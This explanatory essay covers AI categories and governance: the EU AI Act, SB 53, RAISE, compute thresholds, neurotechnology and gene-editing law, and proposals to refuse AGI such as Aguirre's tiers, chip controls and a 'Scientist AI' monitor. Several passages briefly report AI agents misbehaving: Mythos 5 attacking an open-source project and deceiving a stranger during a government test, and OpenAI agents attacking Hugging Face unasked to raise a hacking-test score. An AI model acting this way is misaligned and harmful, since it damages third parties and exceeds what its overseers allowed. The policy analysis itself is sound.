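*Three AI Futures* describes a "Merger" of people with superintelligent machines, a "Utopia" of automated abundance, and "Agentic AI", in which huge numbers of AI agents provide useful services. It considers the first two unlikely and raises concerns about the third. Because these are possible futures rather than kinds of machine, a system can belong to more than one. The essay also does not clearly separate the Merger from the replacement of people by machines. It says Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that machines would replace humanity and switched to a merger only in 2024, although the earlier book already had people merging with their machines.

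Margaryan describes three ways of thinking about AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and recommends the last. That is good advice for someone writing an essay with a chatbot, but as a description of every AI system it has the same fault as Harari's slogan.

Anthis and colleagues drew their categories from an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and from interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: how people make AI, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. This explains why people arguing about AI so often address different questions. Two people can agree that a chatbot is only a tool and still disagree about how fast companies should build the next one.

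In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer the most useful alternative, a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This distinction does not match the one between narrow and general systems. Astra, for example, is far better at research-level mathematics than at professional work.

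### Do sharp categories mislead?

A sceptic could say that all these boundaries are artificial because systems differ by degree. A chatbot becomes more autonomous when someone connects it to a web browser, and a little more so when someone lets it run overnight, but nobody can identify the point at which it becomes a different kind of system.

Labels can also make people feel safe too soon. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that an AI system could threaten humanity's survival without being an AGI or even matching people's abilities. A regulator who watched only for AGI might overlook a narrow tool for designing viruses. California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might be just as disruptive as the large ones it covered.

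The objection is a good one against expecting "AGI" to give a clear signal at a particular moment, but it's much weaker against using the word at all. Children grow up gradually, and a voting age of 18 is somewhat arbitrary, but there is still a large difference between a toddler and an adult. Where the label is disputed, people can instead describe which tasks the system can do, how long it runs without supervision, and what it can access.

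Transhumanism isn't on this scale, though some devices involve both transhumanism and AI, such as the Neuralink speech implant that passes its user's requests to an agent running Grok. Anyone responsible for the implant's safety would have to assess what the operation might do to the patient separately from what the agent might do with the patient's computer.

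## Do laws separate the three?

Lawmakers usually cover AI and changes to people in separate statutes, with different regulators. They distinguish less clearly between narrow and general AI. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States has a category called AGI. A system's legal treatment depends on what people use it for, how many tasks its model can do, and how much computing power its developer used to train the model.

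### Uses and models in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for particular uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. A system is "high-risk" if its maker intends it for a sensitive purpose on the act's list, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device can also be high-risk. Among other things, the maker must check the training data for bias, keep records of what the system does and design it so that a person can oversee it. These requirements don't depend on how general the system is, so a program that ranks CVs must meet them whether it can do nothing else or runs on a large language model.

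The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever people use the models for. The act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Its developer must document it for the companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

Stricter rules apply if the model carries "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Even so, a developer can argue that a large model doesn't carry such risks, and the European Commission can decide that a smaller one does.

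The EU changed the timetable with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cooley, they came into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
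| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments created new bans and gave the EU's AI Office a larger part in enforcement.

The program Dutch tax officials used to choose families for fraud checks would almost certainly count as high-risk today. But the rules for such systems will start 28 months after the rules for general-purpose models, even though the best-documented harm so far comes from narrow systems.

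### Three American states

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the main rules come from the states. California was the first state to act, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tests for a "frontier model". It must be a foundation model, which the act defines as one trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Its training, including any later fine-tuning, must also have taken more than 10^26 operations. A chess program fails the first test however much computing it used. Most of the duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

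Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight.

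New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as inspired by SB 53. All three laws are aimed at large frontier developers.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A published safety plan; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
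| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the others, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with revenue above the same $500 million threshold, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems of any kind, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

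SB 53 probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report one of the clearest examples so far of an agent exceeding its limits, Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project in July 2026. The act defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger during a British government institute's test.

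Congress is considering several bills that would set national rules and override some or all of these state laws. One is a draft by Anthropic, which would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research budget test would cover a rich laboratory that had nothing to sell yet, which California's revenue test would mostly miss.

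### What computing thresholds miss

Legislators have good reasons to like computing thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the figure from its chips and electricity. A model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended using computing only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should examine more closely.

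The amount of computing used to train a model is a bad measure of its generality. By outside estimates, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, took roughly as much computing to train in 2017 as the language model GPT-3 did three years later. This is why SB 53 and the AI Act have a separate test for breadth and use computing mainly to decide which general models might be dangerous.

Computing power isn't a very good measure of danger either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53's threshold would leave out the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although they were far easier to hijack than similar American models in US government tests. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

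On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These counts include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so California's rule about counting fine-tuning doesn't bring these models above 10^26.

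Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic doesn't have to publish transparency reports when it releases them, though it does so anyway, and the act only encourages it to report incidents involving them. Its largest models may still be covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If New York and Illinois kept California's threshold along with its term "large frontier developer", the models below that threshold fall outside all three laws.

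The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53, but the AI Act would presume that it carried systemic risk. Since June, Anthropic has been asking American lawmakers to adopt the 10^25 threshold. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because of the higher threshold.

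A lower threshold would help for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many different tests on one scale and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^25 in about 15 months. Meanwhile, more ordinary models will cross the lower threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that need less computing.

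OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan objected that later training can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. ITHome gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general capability:

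| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with other measures, including auditors who work inside the companies and tests of whether the models can evade monitoring.

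None of these measures depends on where people use a model. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he complained that it regulated systems by size without adequately considering whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53, which he signed a year later, also regulates systems by size, but it requires much less of developers.

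### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so they can only regulate models that others have built. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 such places, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They looked for prohibitions and for requirements to assess large-scale risks, test models and report serious incidents.

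Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these four areas by the end of July 2026. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions covered how people use a system nearly four times as often as they covered its capabilities, so in most cases the authorities can't act until someone has misused a system.

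The study is a working paper and leaves out defence and national security, where governments often exempt themselves from their AI laws and don't publish the rules they follow instead. Schwab and colleagues also made the debatable assumption that loss of control and substantial help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are dangers that "do not attach to narrow AI systems". They therefore included any provision about either danger as a rule for general-purpose AI, even if it never used the term.

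The premise is reasonable for loss of control, since the trading programs in the flash crash were too narrow to get around even a five-second pause. It is much weaker for weapons, because a skilled biologist might get more help from a narrow model that designs virus genomes than from a chatbot. If a country passed a law about such models, the study would count it as governance of general-purpose AI. That probably makes little difference to the totals, since few such laws seem to exist. But a legislator who took the premise as fact might conclude that rules for general-purpose models had dealt with the whole problem.

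### Laws on altering people

No major legal system has a general law on human enhancement. Lawmakers regulate particular techniques instead, treating implants as medical devices, brain recordings as personal data and embryo editing as a matter for fertility law.

In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against employers monitoring staff with brain-reading devices. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, which is one of the few places where an official text separates treatment from enhancement. UNESCO had covered AI in a separate recommendation in 2021.

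Binding protection for brain data is patchy, and the laws that exist differ in what they cover. Chile added protection to its constitution in 2021, and four American states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, then Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it might not apply to a headset maker that only recorded its customers' moods. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information, such as moods guessed from eye movements.

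The rules on heritable gene editing are much stricter. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly permitted it. After He Jiankui's experiment, China made it a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its yearly spending bills to bar the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application for a trial, which has much the same effect.

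Most of these bans apply to medicine as well as enhancement, so they forbid editing an embryo even to prevent a fatal disease. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids genetic changes meant to be inherited, and allows other changes to a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. It therefore also rules out genetic enhancement of adults in the countries that have ratified it.

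These bans on editing don't cover choosing among embryos. American clinics can offer scores for predicted intelligence with little restriction. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list, but The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some patients had got round this limit by using data-protection law to get their embryos' raw genetic data from the clinic, then sending it to an American company for scoring.

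### General models sold as narrow products

In the EU, a recruitment tool that runs on Claude will eventually come under both sets of rules, with Anthropic responsible for the model and the seller for the tool. The weak point is an exemption, since the seller is the first to judge whether it applies. Software for a purpose on the sensitive list isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk and performs only a "narrow procedural task" or preparatory work, unless it profiles people.

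A company that sold the police a tool for summarising witness statements could argue that summarising is only preparatory work. A regulator who accepted this argument would miss the faults that Relins and Birks warn about in the general model inside the tool.

The AI Act doesn't cover military products such as Maven, because it exempts systems sold exclusively for defence or national security. In the United States, SB 53 applies to the company that trained a model, not to one that repackages it. SB 53's rules for frontier models don't apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

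### Biological design tools

Evo 2, one of the models that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used to design working viruses, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each item of data:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

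That is about a forty-fifth of California's threshold and less than a quarter of the EU's. Using more computing power to train such a model wouldn't necessarily bring it under these laws, because SB 53 requires generality and the criteria in the Commission's guidelines include the ability to produce language, or to make images or video from text. Designing genomes isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Countries generally make it a crime to produce a biological weapon by any method, but those laws don't require the developer of a design tool to test it before putting it online.

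The United States briefly had a rule better suited to biological models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have covered Evo 2 but not the original Evo, which the scientists also used to design viruses and which took only about 10^22 operations to train. A rule based on what a tool can design would be more reliable than an even lower threshold, though regulators would need biologists who could test the tool safely.

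### Implants run by general-purpose AI

Suppose a man with a Neuralink speech implant asks the agent running Grok to pay a bill, and it sends his savings to the wrong account. The FDA's review of the implant would focus on whether it was safe and decoded his words correctly, which it did. Neural-data laws protect the recordings from his brain, which nobody has leaked. SB 53 may well cover the model, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that analysts put recent models from xAI, Grok's maker, above 10^26 operations in 2025, but the man's loss is far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for damage.

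In the EU, the software that decodes the man's speech would probably count as high-risk AI inside a medical device from August 2028. The agent's status might depend on whether Neuralink sold it as part of the implant or as a separate service. If the agent made an expensive mistake, he could sue, as any customer could, but unlike other customers he couldn't go back to using a keyboard. Neuralink could replace the model behind his agent overnight, without another operation and perhaps without anyone reviewing the implant again.

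## Can society keep narrow AI and refuse AGI?

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States forbids companies from building AGI. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to ban AGI until people know how to control it, and meanwhile to encourage "Tool AI", which people keep under their direction by limiting its autonomy, its generality or both.

This would still allow some AI that isn't narrow. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter in the online edition of the essay Keep the Future Human, says a general-purpose model of roughly average human ability could be part of a tool, provided that people have guaranteed control over it. Society would keep chatbots as well as chess programs, but refuse machines that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

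### What the plan allows

Aguirre sorts AI systems into five risk tiers. Developers of systems in the second tier or above may need a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Type of system | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | A basic voice assistant | Nothing | Nothing |
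| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, driverless cars, GPT-4 | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | MuZero, which taught itself many different games | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | None in 2025 | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either of two computing limits | None in 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

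Aguirre would put an expert virology program in a higher tier because its subject is dangerous, even if the program were narrow and passive. This partly answers the worry that a ban on AGI would overlook tools for designing viruses.

Only the top tier is an outright ban, but the tier below comes close. Aguirre wants each guarantee to be a number, such as the probability that a system escapes control, together with a reason to believe the number. Nobody can justify such a number for a large language model. He hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down, as programmers can already prove simple facts about short programs. AI has become much better at writing proofs since he published the essay in March 2025, but someone must first state the requirement mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that for "never deceives anyone".

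Some existing systems may already belong in the third tier. A system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks without much supervision, and a general model counts as strongly intelligent if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 clearly meet the first test and arguably the second, although both fall short of what Aguirre calls "full" AGI. A government that adopted his tiers today might have to withdraw products that people already use, which would be much harder than blocking a system that hasn't been built.

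### Enforcing the limits with chips and lawsuits

The two computing limits are 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Aguirre estimates that the running limit equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working together. A model's training total includes the computing used to produce its training data, so a company couldn't avoid the training limit by training a small model on a huge model's answers.

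Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the AI chips themselves. Phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and AI chips could use the same method to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission. Regulators could also check roughly where a chip is. If it answers a signal within a thousandth of a second, it must be within about 150 kilometres of the sender, because light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time.

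He would start with an American pause on training above the limit. The United States would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to set up an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

The training limit has become less effective. In 2025 it was higher than any model had reached. But if the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could now match a model at that limit with about 4 × 10^25 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of the limit, so it wouldn't have stopped them. Aguirre foresaw this problem and would let the agency lower the limit, but the agency would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would make it apply to more harmless models.

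Aguirre would also use liability for enforcement. Normally, someone harmed by a product like this must prove that a company was careless. For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants "strict, joint and several" liability. If an agent destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital could claim the whole loss from either the developer or the company hosting the model, without proving that either had done anything wrong. Executives could face criminal charges for gross negligence. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

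This gives companies a reason to build tools, and legislators could pass it faster than a full set of safety rules. It works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has and nobody can sue after an extinction. Aguirre accepts that governments will need regulation for those.

### Bannon and Rice on the same list

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

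Its signatories agree on little else. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Others include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a retired head of the American armed forces, evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories. Such a broad group could probably agree only because the statement is so short. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus or how to measure public support.

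The statement and Aguirre's plan also cover different machines. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at essentially all of them. A machine that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and did badly at the rest would be a superintelligence under the statement but not a full AGI.

The institute published its poll of Americans at the same time. In it, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is safe, or none ever, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures don't show that, because someone can want regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

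### Bounded services and a scientist without goals

Two other proposals are meant to give people the benefits of very capable AI without building an independent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have superhuman AI in the form of many services, each with a definite task, a budget and a deadline. To design a bridge, one service might draw up several plans, another look for faults in them and a third estimate the costs. An engineer would then choose among the plans. Some services could develop other services, so AI research could speed up without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

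Companies now sell AI as many separate services, but many of these, including Maven, run on the same few general models. This weakens one of Drexler's protections. If the designer and the fault-finder run on the same model, they may miss the same faults, and the fault-finder may accept the designer's bad arguments.

Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would form theories about how the world works, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Training would not reward it for changing anything in the world. It would also try to explain what people write instead of imitating it, so it could learn that people lie without becoming deceptive itself.

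It could be used to check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if it was too risky. The limit would have to be very strict, because an agent that took 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, would have almost a 10% chance of causing one (1 − 0.99999^10,000).

### Do tools turn into agents?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would turn such tools into agents.

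Part of the argument is that human approval slows agents down. Suppose an agent can finish a job of 100 steps in ten minutes. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step, the job takes an hour, and the person can do nothing else in that time. A company that drops the approvals will undercut one that keeps them. Gwern also argued that agents learn more because they can choose which experiment to run or which part of a problem to spend more time on, while other systems have to work with whatever people give them. So even a customer who only wants good answers may prefer an agent.

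Much of what happened in 2026 fits this prediction. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them for its more expensive subscriptions in September and extended them to the 20-dollar subscription on December 2. Astra's success at unfamiliar games supports the point about learning, because Astra wrote programs and tested them against what happened instead of only thinking about the rules.

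Aguirre would allow a personal assistant that is general and autonomous as long as it is weak. That exception made sense for the assistants of early 2025. It wouldn't cover Dots if they run on anything like Astra.

But Gwern's argument is about what companies do when nothing stops them. Airliners can fly themselves for most of a journey, and airlines would save money by flying without pilots, but they still employ pilots because the law requires it. Competition makes it hard for one company to keep holding back alone, but it is less of a problem when a rule binds every company and somebody enforces it.

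Users can also add autonomy themselves, which is a harder problem. With a few lines of code, a user could query a question-answering system for the step most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that step, feed the result back to the system and repeat. This would work on a Scientist AI too, unless its owners controlled who could use it and for what. The owners would not have that control if anyone could download the model.

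Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. To allow for this, he assigns systems to tiers by what people could easily make them do, as well as by what they do when sold. But then hardly any expert-level general model would count as passive, so the plan would leave much less room for the powerful question-answering systems he wants society to keep.

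### Which benefits need a general model?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, though he admits that some cures would come later, which he calls "a real cost". He points out that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as training GPT-4, so a limit on computing would hardly affect tools like it.

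He also argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy its benefits. That is true only if "everyone" means mostly people who aren't born yet. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year delay. Nobody knows how many of them AGI would have saved, and it could be very few if AGI went wrong.

Two results from 2026 show how the benefits differ. The Swedish breast-screening trial, whose findings on interval cancers appeared early in the year, used software that only reads mammograms. It helped radiologists find more cancers with less work. Because the software's task was fixed, researchers could decide in advance what would count as failure.

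The scientific result is OpenAI's September proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem. One of the company's internal models found it. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for generations, so nobody could have trained a narrow system on examples of the right answer. Even so, the work may not have needed a general model. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system built only for proving theorems, helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a much better system of that kind might have found the Navier–Stokes proof.

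Mathematics is also unusually safe work for a general model, because a computer can check each line of a proof regardless of what the model was trying to do. But the model keeps its other abilities while it works. OpenAI used Astra to check this proof, and the company rates the same model's hacking ability as "Critical".

The case for generality is stronger for work without fixed boundaries, such as running a research project from first idea to final experiment, or helping someone with whatever comes up that day. Even driving may be this kind of work. Aguirre notes that it looks narrow but takes a lot of general knowledge to do reliably, and Waymo's trouble with roadworks seems to support his point.

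Medicine needs both kinds of work, but even a very clever machine wouldn't remove every delay. Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. An AGI that found the drug instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. To save more time, it would have to shorten the trials or find drugs that fail them less often.

### Would rival countries keep the bargain?

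Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they slowed down together. A government can solve this for companies in its own country by passing a law, but no government has that power over both the United States and China.

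President Trump sees AI as a race of this kind. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote in a September post (Republic World, *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). This assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, and if he is right, the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country would gain by building one while the other held back. Each would only need assurance that the other had stopped too, which is much easier to negotiate. So a treaty's prospects depend partly on whether both governments come to believe Aguirre's argument.

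They would also have to be able to check compliance. Aguirre relies on one Dutch company, ASML, making the machines needed for the best AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making most of the chips. But China is developing its own chips. And if the computing needed keeps falling sixfold a year, a job that takes 100,000 chips now will take fewer than 3,000 in two years, and a building that holds so few chips will be much harder for inspectors to spot.

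Aguirre cites as a hopeful precedent that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although doing so is probably possible. He acknowledges that armies chose not to, and that attempts to stop a great power from developing something it badly wants have a poor record.

### Pacing is not refusing

The people who run the leading laboratories now say they want to slow down, but none proposes to give up AGI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 laboratory employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

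Amodei went further on September 12, writing that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets without being asked to. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a hacking test. Amodei thought that a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

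Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

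Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, while Trump dismissed it as "a hoax". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. Sacks added that the laboratories could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were that frightening.

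Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of racing but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down, which is a good reason to have someone else set the pace but not a reason to reject a slower one.

China's response wasn't encouraging either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. According to Republic World, experts quoted in the state-run Global Times complained that this sort of framing turns a shared safety problem into a contest between countries. It is hard to ask China to slow down while promising to keep it behind. Still, the two governments have taken steps towards a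 hotline for reporting AI incidents.

On September 29, Trump announced a voluntary accord on what his government now calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of checks: controls on what models can do, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

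In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". At the end of the month he said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Six weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, but the delay falls far short of Aguirre's plan. The ban that Casar and Sanders proposed in Congress is much closer to that plan.

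The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants control over AI without a ban on AGI. On November 30 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

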